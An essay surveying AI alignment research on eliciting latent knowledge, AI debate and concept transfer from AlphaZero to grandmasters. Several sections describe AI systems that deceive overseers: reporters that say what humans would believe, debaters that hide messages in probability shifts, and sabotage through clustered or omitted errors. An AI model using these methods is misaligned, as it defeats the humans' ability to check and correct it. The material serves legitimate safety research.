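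A reader asked for an example of a method that would solve the problem but need too much computing power. One of the people who devised the vault example replied that doing science with AI help seemed to work if given enough. The report stressed the computing requirement partly because it would otherwise have needed increasingly strange counterexamples. The respondent also acknowledged that gradient descent might find facts that people never would, but the main argument doesn't depend on such facts.

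It is a conjecture that people doing science would need more resources than gradient descent to learn some things. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can with similar resources, though they did not see how anyone would show this. The AlphaFold comparison makes a gap easy to imagine but doesn't measure one.

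### A hypothesis with no diamond in it

If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than science does, people could try using it to improve their own understanding of the world. One way to try this is imitative generalisation, which searches for the human-usable hypothesis that best predicts the data. With as much computation as it took to train the vault's AI, the search might find a hypothesis that is as good as the AI's and includes the fact about transistors. A person using that hypothesis could then operate the vault and label the results.

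Christiano and colleagues mention that an unusual kind of debate might achieve something similar. Each debater would propose a whole model of the world, and the judge would compare the proposals by testing them against the training data. A single statement could be about as long as the list of numbers that defines the debater's own network.

Ideally, the winning hypothesis would add facts about transistors and leave familiar ideas such as "diamond" and "robber" alone. But the search selects mainly for good predictions, and the best predictions might come from a hypothesis that uses neither idea. Such a hypothesis might consist of an enormous table of numbers, a rule for updating it and a rule for turning it into a picture. A person could follow the rules and predict every frame of the video correctly. But to tell whether the diamond was on its pedestal, she could only look at the picture,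 as she would have done without the table.

A hypothesis could also keep a quantity called "diamond" but change what it stands for. This might be worse, because the person might not notice the change.

The easiest mismatch to picture is one like that between tables and atoms, but Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely. An AI might also predict social changes from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, where a network's internal workings don't resemble anything people would call a concept. They had some reason to worry in 2021, when researchers could recognise some structures inside large language models but not many others. But they also thought the models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet identified.

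### Choosing between reporters when the labels agree

People might still work out what the table of numbers means. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us a program that simulates our universe, along with enough computing power to run it and a way to see the result. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules from scratch, but matching the program to familiar objects might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it.

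A large enough debate could, in principle, carry out this investigation. But developers would need to know how people recognise the right match for any model the search might produce, and Christiano and colleagues could not explain this. Without that knowledge, training a reporter on human answers might still produce a human simulator, though a better one, because it would simulate a person who had learned everything they could from debate and search. Every improvement in the judge makes the human simulator right about more cases and harder to detect.

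Developers could instead penalise the human simulator for some other difference between the reporters, such as complexity. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world, while the direct translator needs only rules for translating the AI's concepts into human ones. A penalty on complexity would therefore favour the direct translator if those rules were simple enough. But the more the AI's concepts differ from human ones, the more rules the translator needs. Translating from fields to atoms, then to molecules, to solid objects and finally to people might take more rules than describing how a person thinks.

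Checking answers for consistency may be more promising. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the edge of the fake picture is visible in only one plan's video. A human simulator would report tampering only for that plan, and a person who compared the answers might become suspicious. To avoid this, the human simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible questions, and answering truthfully might take less computation.

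Christiano and colleagues cite a result in complexity theory that gives this idea some support. Two systems that cooperate but can't communicate can help a limited checker decide more questions than two systems that compete. Neither knows what the checker has asked the other, so they struggle to maintain a shared lie. Cross-examination applies the same idea to debate. Even so, Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter could always find a way to look consistent without being honest, and that finding it might sometimes be easy. They say their argument for this is far from watertight.

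Christiano put the chance of solving the worst-case problem at perhaps 50%. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that published the vault example, offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It later worked on the presumption of independence, the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. It described formalising this as an open problem central to its approach.

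### Two translations of the same video

Christiano has also expressed the difference between the reporters mathematically. A person's model of the world is $W = (S, P, \Omega, O)$:

- $S$ is the set of possible histories, described in human terms.
- $P$ gives the probability of each history before the person has seen anything.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- $O$ gives the observation that each history would produce.

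The AI's model is $W' = (S', P', \Omega, O')$. Both models use the same $\Omega$, because the person and the AI see the same videos, but everything else can differ.

An ideal reasoner with the person's model sees an observation $\omega$, works out how likely each history is, and answers a question $q$:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}(q, P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)).$$

The human simulator aims to give this answer. The direct translator needs a map $c: S' \to S$, which converts a history in the AI's terms into the same history in human terms:

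$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}(q, c(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega))).$$

For example, $c$ might group small pieces of matter into chairs and tables. The human simulator in effect uses a different map,

$$c^*(s') = P(s \mid O(s)=O'(s')).$$

This translation takes a history from the AI's model, generates the video that would result, and gives the beliefs a person would form after watching it. It loses every fact that does not affect the video, and it mistranslates any fact the video is misleading about.

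Suppose $\omega$ contains a video of the diamond on its pedestal and a log of the vault's actions. Before seeing either, the person gives a probability of 0.95 to the history in which the diamond is present and the camera shows it. The history in which someone has hacked the camera to produce this video gets 0.001. The remaining histories would have produced a different video. The log means nothing to the person and seems to fit either story equally well. After watching, the person's probability that the diamond is present is

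$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.001} \approx 0.999.$$

The AI recognises the log as an attack on the camera's memory and is practically certain that the diamond is gone. The map $c$ takes the AI's history to "hacked", so the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone. The map $c^*$ generates the video from the same history and gives a 99.9% chance that the diamond is there.

The person has reasoned correctly from what they believe about cameras and burglars, so watching the video again, or more carefully, would not change their answer.

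Training might favour $c^*$ because $c^*$ needs only $P$ and $O$, which describe how a person thinks. People probably have fairly simple pictures of the world, but $c$ need not be simple. Christiano was not confident in this argument and thought that $c$ might be simple too.

Christiano also had an idea for telling the maps apart. If the hack changes slightly, so that one corner of the video flickers, the direct translator's answer changes only from "hacked" to "hacked, with a flicker", while the human simulator's answer jumps from "present" to "hacked". Developers could look for such jumps, but they would first have to know which changes inside the AI's model count as slight. Christiano saw no reliable way to find out without already having the translation.

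### Whether an opponent could reveal the hack

The vault example has a predictor and a reporter but no opponent. In a debate, if Alice said that the diamond was safe, Bob could reply that someone had hacked the camera, which the judge would understand.

The researcher Alex Ray suggested adding two AI barristers to the vault. One would present evidence and reasoning to persuade the person to approve a plan, and the other would argue for rejecting it. Ray expected this to bring out any knowledge that had a compact explanation. He recognized that obfuscated arguments might cause trouble, but thought the person could just disbelieve any argument they found obfuscated. Since Christiano had helped invent debate, Ray assumed he was missing something and asked what it was.

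The judge can easily understand Bob's statement but also needs a reason to believe it. Bob's job in the debate is to argue that the diamond is gone, so he would say that someone had hacked the camera even if nobody had, and his statement alone is not evidence either way. With the probabilities above, the judge starts at odds of 950 to 1 against a hack. To bring the odds to even, Bob needs evidence that is 950 times as likely if someone has hacked the camera as if nobody has.

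Sometimes Bob will have evidence that the judge can check. If the burglar has put up a picture of the diamond, Bob might point out that the diamond's shadow has not moved all afternoon, although the sunlight on the wall has. The judge can confirm this in the video. A judge watching alone might have missed the shadow, so the debaters would catch some tricks that the vault's human raters would not.

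The attack on the camera's memory is harder to reveal. Bob says a set of instructions corrupts the memory, and Alice says the instructions are routine maintenance. The judge doesn't know the relevant physics, and Bob may not be able to explain it. He may know only the connections the predictor learned between certain instructions and later videos.

One of the people who devised the vault example gave Ray a similar answer. The predictor's Bayes net may work "just because", with no further reason that a person would recognise. To use that net to convince the judge of anything, a barrister would have to argue that the whole net explains reality well and that it implies the conclusion about the diamond. Debate can't really handle this kind of argument.

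Ray was still puzzled because the fact seemed simple. If the person learned that the diamond was gone, they would reject the plan. The reply was that a simple fact can be a small part of an enormous computation. The judge can read that part, but there may be no proof of manageable length that it is the right one. Alice can offer a different part, equally short and clear, that would lead the judge to the opposite verdict.

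Ray then asked whether it would be enough for the system to produce any fragment that made the person reject the plan. He was told that the person chooses what to ask about, and the model should report what that part of the computation contains instead of inventing something. Ray said he had been missing this. He had imagined a system that chose which fragments to present, as a debater does.

This exchange shows why debate isn't guaranteed to work here, but a real debate might go better. Bob could propose running the same instructions on a spare camera while a person stood beside it. If the spare camera began to show things that weren't there, the judge would have strong evidence without learning any physics, just as a novice can see who has won a game of Go. The hack would stay hidden only if every such test were too expensive or dangerous, or gave results that the judge couldn't interpret.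 For example, Bob might suggest a new kind of sensor, but the judge would have to take his word for what its readings meant.

A cautious judge could reject any plan that one of the debaters called a hack. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues similarly recommend training many different reporters and distrusting a plan if any of them reports tampering. They expect a faulty reporter to say what a person would have believed, so an alarm that no person would have raised is probably genuine. They warn that this reasoning fails once training rewards a reporter for saying alarming things. Debate rewards Bob for saying such things. If the judge always believed Bob's unsupported alarms, Bob would raise one about every plan, and the vault could never do anything.

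A trustworthy reporter would make the debate much easier. In a different context, Christiano and colleagues imagine two AI systems that debate a decision and support their predictions by using a solution to ELK to question the predictor. Bob could then ask, in front of the judge, whether the diamond was on its pedestal. A direct translator would answer "no", which would be strong evidence for Bob, but a human simulator would answer "yes", and Alice would win.

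### A proof about a single reporter

An honest reporter can be hard to train even when the AI and its developers share all their concepts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its rewards affect one another.

In one example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports but have no direct measurement of sunshine. They can reward a correct answer about temperature by checking it against the report, but they can't do this for sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

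Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that questions refer to those variables without ambiguity. This rules out an ontology mismatch. They also assume that the AI is never mistaken about what it directly observes. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. Let $Y$ be the quantity in question, $\mathcal{M}^A$ the AI's model and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ the information it has when it answers. The answer $y$ is honest if, for every alternative $\hat{y}$,

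$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \geq \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D).$$

In suitable environments, if an AI is capable enough and has enough information, its answers are honest exactly when they are true. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem like a good way to train an honest AI.

Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty and gets every label right during training. An AI could learn either to report whether a program is correct or to predict the engineer's label. Both policies earn full reward in training, but they give different answers when the AI later sees a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. An honest AI calls the program faulty, while one that predicts the engineer's label calls it correct. Friedl and colleagues call the second AI an evaluation simulator, which is like a human simulator except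 that the evaluator need not be a person.

Their main theorem covers training methods that do not favor one "robustly capable" agent over another. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the most reward available in every situation used for training. If the evaluator rewards its own best guess and makes no mistakes during training, but would make some elsewhere, these methods may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

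Another theorem covers an evaluator that makes mistakes during training. If the AI can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the engineer always overlooks the same kind of fault, an AI has to overlook it too to earn the highest reward.

The main theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a method can't guarantee honesty if it evaluates only an agent's behaviour and doesn't favour some agents over others that behave equally well. It doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. Developers could still try to inspect the network's internal workings, or find a learning procedure that tends to produce honest agents.

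The theorem also doesn't cover two competing reporters. Friedl and colleagues model one agent that answers and one evaluator that grades it, with no opponent whose arguments could change what the evaluator notices. The result might extend to debate if the evaluator is a judge who has heard both sides. The proof would have to allow for the debaters' influence on the judge. It would also need at least one situation outside training in which the judge still reaches the wrong verdict. The attack on the camera's memory would be one, if Bob had no evidence the judge could use.

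## Whether the judge needs the part that cannot be translated

The judge in the vault example can reject the plan without knowing how someone could corrupt a camera's memory. The judge only needs to know that the diamond would be gone, which anyone can understand. This suggests, in reply to the objection, that people may be able to supervise an AI safely with answers to questions they can already ask, even though much of what it knows may never reach the judge.

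Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation. A narrow question already means something to the person asking it, and its answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. "Is the diamond in the vault?" is narrow, while a request to explain an unknown branch of physics is not. Christiano and colleagues accept that there may be important events people have no way of asking about.

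Narrow answers can leave out a lot. Suppose a camera shows a man eating breakfast in his kitchen, as he does every day. The camera might be pointing at a recording, or an actor might have replaced him. The AI doesn't have to explain how anyone arranged this. If the method is beyond human understanding, Christiano and colleagues would even accept the answer that the scene looks normal by chance. People would still learn that the ordinary explanation for what they see is false.

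They think this may be enough for safety because people don't have to settle every question about the future now. If AI systems keep people alive, healthy and free to learn, people can leave the hard questions until they are wiser. Borderline cases also matter less than they might seem to, because if it is unclear whether a plan leaves people alive and well, something has already gone wrong and people can reject the plan.

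Christiano and colleagues sketch how an AI might act on such answers. A woman compares the versions of herself that would exist tomorrow under different plans, and picks the one she would most trust to make the next choice. If she would miss a meal under one plan, she would probably prefer another. The version she picks then chooses among versions of herself for the following day, and so on, until one of them knows enough to judge the long-term results. The AI predicts all these choices. Small errors could build up along the chain, but people run a similar risk without AI, since what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow.

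### Why untranslated facts might be harmless

Earlier in 2021, Christiano considered whether an honest translation into human concepts could leave out something vital. Suppose an AI knows about bacteria and the people it works for don't. Its translation would omit where the bacteria are and keep only the fact that a patient is sick. To those people, sickness would seem to come and go unpredictably. If they also lacked the concept of sickness, the patient's coughing would seem random.

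His more worrying example was an AI that builds tiny machines for which people have no concepts. His argument has four steps:

1. The translation leaves out the machines, so people appear to be running their own affairs.
2. In reality, the machines could easily overpower people, and computers built from them are steering the future. People who ask "Are we in control?" may get the wrong answer, even from an honest translation.
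3. To harm people, the machines must affect something people care about, such as their safety or their ability to think things through. People can describe these things in their own concepts.
4. The AI can therefore report the harmful effects without describing the machines.

For example, the machines might slightly alter seemingly random events in people's brains so that people eventually decide to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI knows that these events all favour paperclips, it can tell people so, and they will know not to trust their conclusions.

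A judge could sometimes check a claim like this. Suppose people made 1,000 decisions that they regarded as toss-ups, and 600 of those decisions favoured paperclips. Fair coin tosses would give about 500, and very rarely more than 550. Bob could show the judge the count without mentioning machines. But if nobody has carried out the plan yet, there is nothing to count, and the judge may have no more reason to believe Bob than in the case of the hacked camera.

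Christiano raised two objections himself. One was that an AI might look only a few weeks ahead, while people might need decades to notice the harm. He answered that an AI that causes such harm, or could prevent it, must be reasoning about the long term, however abstractly. People need the conclusions of that reasoning, which don't have to mention the machines.

The other objection was that the reasoning might take place in computers made of tiny machines, which the translation also leaves out. Christiano replied that the AI must then either simulate those computers or have some general reason to expect a certain result from them. In both cases the knowledge is in the AI, and a good elicitation method could reach it. He conceded that this might be difficult, but thought mismatched concepts would no longer be the cause.

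Christiano had expected the problem to be severe before he worked through it, and he called his new view tentative. That view depends on people being otherwise competitive with their AI. Suppose a rival AI can use its knowledge of tiny machines to gain money and influence, while people can use only what their own AI can translate. People might understand every loss they suffered and still be unable to prevent it. His argument also assumes that the translation is honest.

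### Harm that appears years later

Narrow elicitation allows some interference to go unreported. If someone asks a man for a random number and he says seven, people expect no explanation except chance, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" even if a tiny machine in his brain had led him to say seven. But if he says that Paris is the capital of France, people assume he learned this and remembers it. If a machine had replaced the part of his brain that held this memory and supplied the answer, Christiano and colleagues would not accept "he remembered", because it would be false.

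This leaves room for manipulation through events that people attribute to chance. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips and carefully chooses a ten-second advert. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. She could examine each day in between and find nothing wrong. Narrow questions would not reveal what the advert had done, because they can't distinguish a clever plan from noise when people don't understand how the plan works.

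Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing possible futures. Before she saw the advert, the viewer would not have cared much which of many adverts she watched. If only one in a thousand of them would have left her devoted to paperclips, the AI can treat that outcome as suspect without knowing how the advert works. This assumes that manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it.

But an unusual outcome can also be the right one. Suppose people would slowly lose their reason in most atmospheres unlike today's. Comparing outcomes across many possible atmospheres would then make sanity look unusual. Christiano and colleagues would allow for this by favouring conditions close to those people are adapted to. The method also needs the AI to work out what would have happened if a hostile AI had acted differently, which even a solution to ELK might not make possible. They call the approach their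 best current guess.

The claim that harm must eventually show up in terms humans understand may therefore be true and still not help a judge who has to decide today. Two debaters could argue about what the viewer would have wanted after seeing a different advert, but nobody could observe that outcome to find out who was right.

### Questions with no clear translation

Some human questions rest on concepts that don't quite fit the world. Suppose an AI knows that a virus causes flu, while the people supervising it believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, spreads disease. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the supervisors ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say "yes", because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests, the answer should be "no", even though people would see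 the same pattern.

These answers are sensible, but an opposing debater could reasonably argue against either. A person who hears "yes" might also burn incense when she should wash her hands. Christiano and colleagues consider the right answer a philosophical question and wouldn't reject a training method for getting it wrong. Christiano noticed a similar difficulty with the bacteria. If a patient has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, the translation may have to round the truth to "sick" or "not sick". He thought it would be better if the AI could convey some of the nuance, but didn't think safety required it.

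Asking how something came about can avoid some of these difficulties. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing fields, with no single object that corresponds to a chair. If someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, the AI should still say "yes" if nobody has touched it. If someone has secretly swapped it for an identical one, the claim "it looks the same because nothing happened to it" would be false. That claim would also be false if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, although people might disagree about whether the result was the same chair.

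Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to an AI that has been asked for a strawberry. People may not be able to say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but they can ask whether the object came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. A judge could follow this history without defining a strawberry. The method works less well for something new, because its history doesn't lead back to anything familiar.

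### How much error the safety case allows

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched a safety case for debate that applies a similar idea to an AI that helps a company with AI research. One copy of the AI answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends out something like a research paper. The developers reset the data centre after each run. They ask only conceptual and experimental questions, and exclude those that involve value judgements.

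In its sketch, UK AISI allows the AI to be wrong sometimes. It argues that debate training can bring the share of wrong answers below a small number, $\varepsilon$, and that continued training during use can keep it there. The remaining mistakes must be too few to cause an unacceptable outcome. To be cautious, UK AISI assumes that every mistake does as much damage as possible. It also proposes holding several debates about each finished paper and using the paper only if it passes them all.

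Suppose it takes five harmful actions to sabotage a research project, and the AI takes 1,000 actions in each run. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would make one mistake per run on average. But it would have the same average if it made five mistakes in every fifth run and none in the others. The safety case therefore has to show that mistakes can't cluster in this way and that the AI can't coordinate across separate runs. The argument doesn't apply where a single mistake could be disastrous.

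The safety case needs human judgements with few systematic errors and a model that imitates those judgements accurately during training. Developers could hold trial debates about mathematics, where they can check the answers, but people might be less reliable on questions whose answers can't be checked. Nobody yet knows how low the error has to be. UK AISI expects this to be one of the most challenging parts of the safety case.

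The sketch also acknowledges that debate could be undermined if some truths can be known only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. This would reduce the range of questions debate can answer. UK AISI is more worried about false claims that can be argued convincingly.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that UK AISI's sketch could avoid the problem of elicitation. The sketch requires a guarantee that debaters don't hold back arguments that would earn them a high reward. In the discussion of the sketch, he argued that a guarantee that held in the worst case would be almost as hard to obtain as a way to elicit arbitrary knowledge. Part of the difficulty might be translating the AI's concepts. The objection is less serious for the weaker systems that the sketch covers, where a less complete guarantee might be enough.

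### When people want to use the knowledge

People might want an AI's knowledge to cure a disease or design a better battery, as well as to avoid harm. Narrow answers can help with these goals too. A doctor who learns that a drug will cure her patient can use that answer without knowing how the drug works, and she can check it if the drug is safe to try. But if the evidence for an untested drug depends on concepts she lacks, a debate may give her no good reason to choose it, and her patient won't get the drug.

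Wei Dai, who has written about the role of philosophy in AI safety, raised a version of this problem with UK AISI. He worried that people in AI debates would face questions far outside their experience and might rely on mistaken theories to answer them. He asked what would happen if a debate system had to answer every physics question with Newton's theory. He expected disastrous results, especially if anyone tried to exploit its mistakes.

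Geoffrey Irving replied that people don't need the better theory to notice where the old one might fail. Suppose people know theory A and only AI systems know the more accurate theory B. A debater may be able to show that a question involves speeds or distances at which nobody has tested theory A. The judge can then decline to answer without hearing about theory B. Physicists saw signs that Newton's theory had limits long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

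Irving called the result a capability cap, because the AI systems know theory B but people can't use it. He accepted that this would be a serious problem if people needed theory B to keep up with hostile AI systems, so his reply depends on much the same condition as Christiano's argument about the tiny machines. Dai also doubted that people could identify the limits of their philosophical theories as clearly as physicists can with Newton's.

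### Steering a judge who gets the answer right

A debater may be able to influence a judge without affecting the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, and has plenty of evidence to choose from. She also wants the judge to think the owners neglected its maintenance. If she picks true evidence that hints at neglect, she can win the debate and also influence what the judge thinks about the maintenance, even though nobody debated it.

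The paper represents this with two scores. $\Phi$ measures how well Alice does at her official task, which is to win, and $\Psi$ measures how far she achieves her hidden aim. She tries to maximise

$$\Phi + \lambda\Psi,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight she gives the hidden aim, while keeping her expected $\Phi$ above an acceptable level. She can do this whenever several good arguments would win and some of them serve her hidden aim better than others.

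The paper then studies the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states the probability that each next digit in a long computation will be a 1, and Bob can challenge her probabilities. The debaters use each probability to draw a 0 or a 1 at random. Alice sends a hidden "yes" by raising all her probabilities by a tiny amount, $\Delta$, or a hidden "no" by lowering them by the same amount.

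The paper proves that small shifts barely affect her chance of winning. In the most favourable case the theorem covers, where errors in single steps have little effect on the final answer, any shift below 1/2,400 changes that chance by less than 1.4 percentage points. Meanwhile, the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling.

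For example, in 5.76 million coin tosses, a shift of 1/2,400 towards heads would produce about 2,400 extra heads, compared with ordinary random variation of about 1,200. Someone who knew what to look for could read the hidden "yes" or "no" correctly about 98% of the time. If Alice halved the shift, she would need four times as many tosses to send the message as reliably.

This result is about how much information the transcript contains. It doesn't show that a judge would notice the message or believe it, and a person wouldn't count millions of digits to find it. The bridge example seems a more realistic way to influence people, but the paper doesn't test it on anyone. The theorem shows that rules that check only whether each statement is accurate can leave a debater free to use those statements for another purpose.

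The paper proposes letting Bob also challenge a run of figures that all err in the same direction. If the judge averages the errors over $W$ steps, Bob can expose a steady shift about $\sqrt{W}$ times smaller than before. Under the paper's bounds, $W$ must exceed 256 before this is guaranteed to catch any of the shifts that the earlier theorem shows carry almost no penalty. The method gives the judge more work, and its guarantee covers only messages hidden in steady shifts.

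If the judge suspected that Alice was hinting at neglect, a second debate could address whether neglect had caused the damage. The reply to the objection still applies to this narrow question, but somebody has to think of asking it. *Unexploitable search*, from UK AISI's alignment team, describes a case in which the necessary question might not occur to anyone. A company asks an AI which experiments to run, and each piece of advice is sound, but the AI never mentions what its developers have overlooked. An opponent could point out an omission if the developers would recognise it as a problem. In the discussion of the proposal, a critic noted that some flaws may be so subtle that people wouldn't recognise them even with the best possible explanation.

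The proposal tries to prevent such choices without requiring people to recognise them. Bob secretly picks a test for bad answers, and Alice then gives an answer. If it passes Bob's test, Alice wins. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar answer that passes and scores about as well. Because Alice doesn't know the test, she does best by varying her answers, which makes it hard for her to pursue one hidden aim across many questions. As with the paperclip advert, nobody has to know how the manipulation works.

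The initial goal is only that at least half of Alice's answers be good, which should hold if every bad answer has a good one near it that scores about as well. The critic objected that Bob could reverse his test and reject good answers, pushing an Alice who would otherwise always be honest into giving bad ones. The reply was that it is harder for a bad answer to score highly, so the game would not treat good and bad answers alike. But the reply included a concession that the assumption needed to make bad answers rare, rather than merely varied, was very strong and probably false for hidden flaws in computer code.

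## Teaching people concepts that an AI has learned

A judge can answer narrow questions using the concepts she already has. But people can also learn new concepts, and a judge who had learned one of the AI's concepts would not need it translated. Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn an AI's concepts, because programs have played better than people for decades, and centuries of recorded games show fairly well what people know about chess.

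*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. The researchers then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue. When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations.

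To find such a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that its search had considered. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of the worse one. The method looks for a list of weights $v$ such that, at every step,

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^-,$$

and it favours lists in which most of the weights are zero. Suppose each position had only three activations, which were (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 4) in the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would then give 5 for the chosen line and 1 for the worse one, which suggests that the middle number tracks something that made the chosen line better. A single comparison would fit many different directions, so Schut and colleagues used several worse lines that branched off at different points. For plans that work by avoiding something,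 such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers chose which positions and layers to search, though they didn't specify which ideas to look for. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength chose different moves, so that the ideas would be ones AlphaZero had learned late in training. They also picked layers in which AlphaZero's games covered more independent directions than grandmasters' games did (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer). A higher count is only a rough sign of new ideas, since one idea might take up several directions.

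### What the filters threw away

Many of the directions represented ideas that were already familiar or that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether teaching each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could help it play better.

1. They collected example positions in which the concept's direction separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one.
2. They picked the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one about the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions.
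3. They trained this student to match the finished AlphaZero on some of the examples.
4. They tested it on the others.

For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on examples of a concept learned to handle it faster. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions, so the examples may have taught them something broader than the concept.

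The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction using the main directions from AlphaZero's games, and then using the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match.

The rule for choosing a student removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 175 of every 10,000 candidates. A discarded candidate might have been an idea that even early versions of AlphaZero had, a quirk of one position, or a real idea that nobody can teach with a few examples. The objection to debate is about that last kind of knowledge. The filters don't distinguish between these cases, and the 97.6% is not a count of concepts that a student tried and failed to learn.

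The study can therefore show that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but it doesn't estimate how much. The student was also a poor stand-in for a person because it had the same design as its teacher and had already gone through part of the same training. A concept it learned easily might still be hard for a grandmaster.

### What four grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

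| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move was useful, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed. AlphaZero could later give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four.

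With so few puzzles, luck could account for some of the improvement. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If teaching had no effect, and gains and losses were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing at least eight gains among the ten concepts that changed. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because results this varied imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain is still large by comparison, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

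Unlike the test with AI students, the human study also had no control group that studied random AlphaZero positions. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

The grandmasters learned without a definition, and it isn't clear that anyone could have given them one. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what two puzzles for the same concept had in common. A debate judge might also learn to use a concept that neither debater can explain, as people learn to recognise a voice. But a judge who agrees with AlphaZero 47% of the time would still misjudge many individual positions. The grandmasters were also among the best chess players in the world, and Schut and colleagues chose them because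 they were the most likely to grasp new ideas.

### New words for machine concepts

Examples are a slow way to refer to an idea. Chess players can just say "fork" or "pin" because earlier players agreed on the words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining such words for concepts that machines have and people lack.

In response to the objection that existing words are enough, they accept that a long description may be able to stand in for any missing word, but ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time one came up. People also combine words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be hard to do with page-long descriptions. A new word might also discourage people from reading too much into a network. Researchers once gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit whose activity roughly matched whether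 a text was positive or negative. A new word would have reminded people that the unit might not track quite what they mean by sentiment.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that a new word doesn't by itself make people understand the concept it names. They expect a word to succeed only if its meaning is just beyond what people already understand.

One of their experiments tried to capture a language model's standard for a good answer. They had the model, Gemma, write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a new word to elicit the kind of answer it had scored highest. When they asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this new sense, they got effusive prose. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, they got a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. Gemma did tend to give refusals its lowest scores, so the word had captured part of that standard. The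 word had a modest effect on the scores, with the "good" answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 and the others 3.2.

### How a model describes a word it has learned

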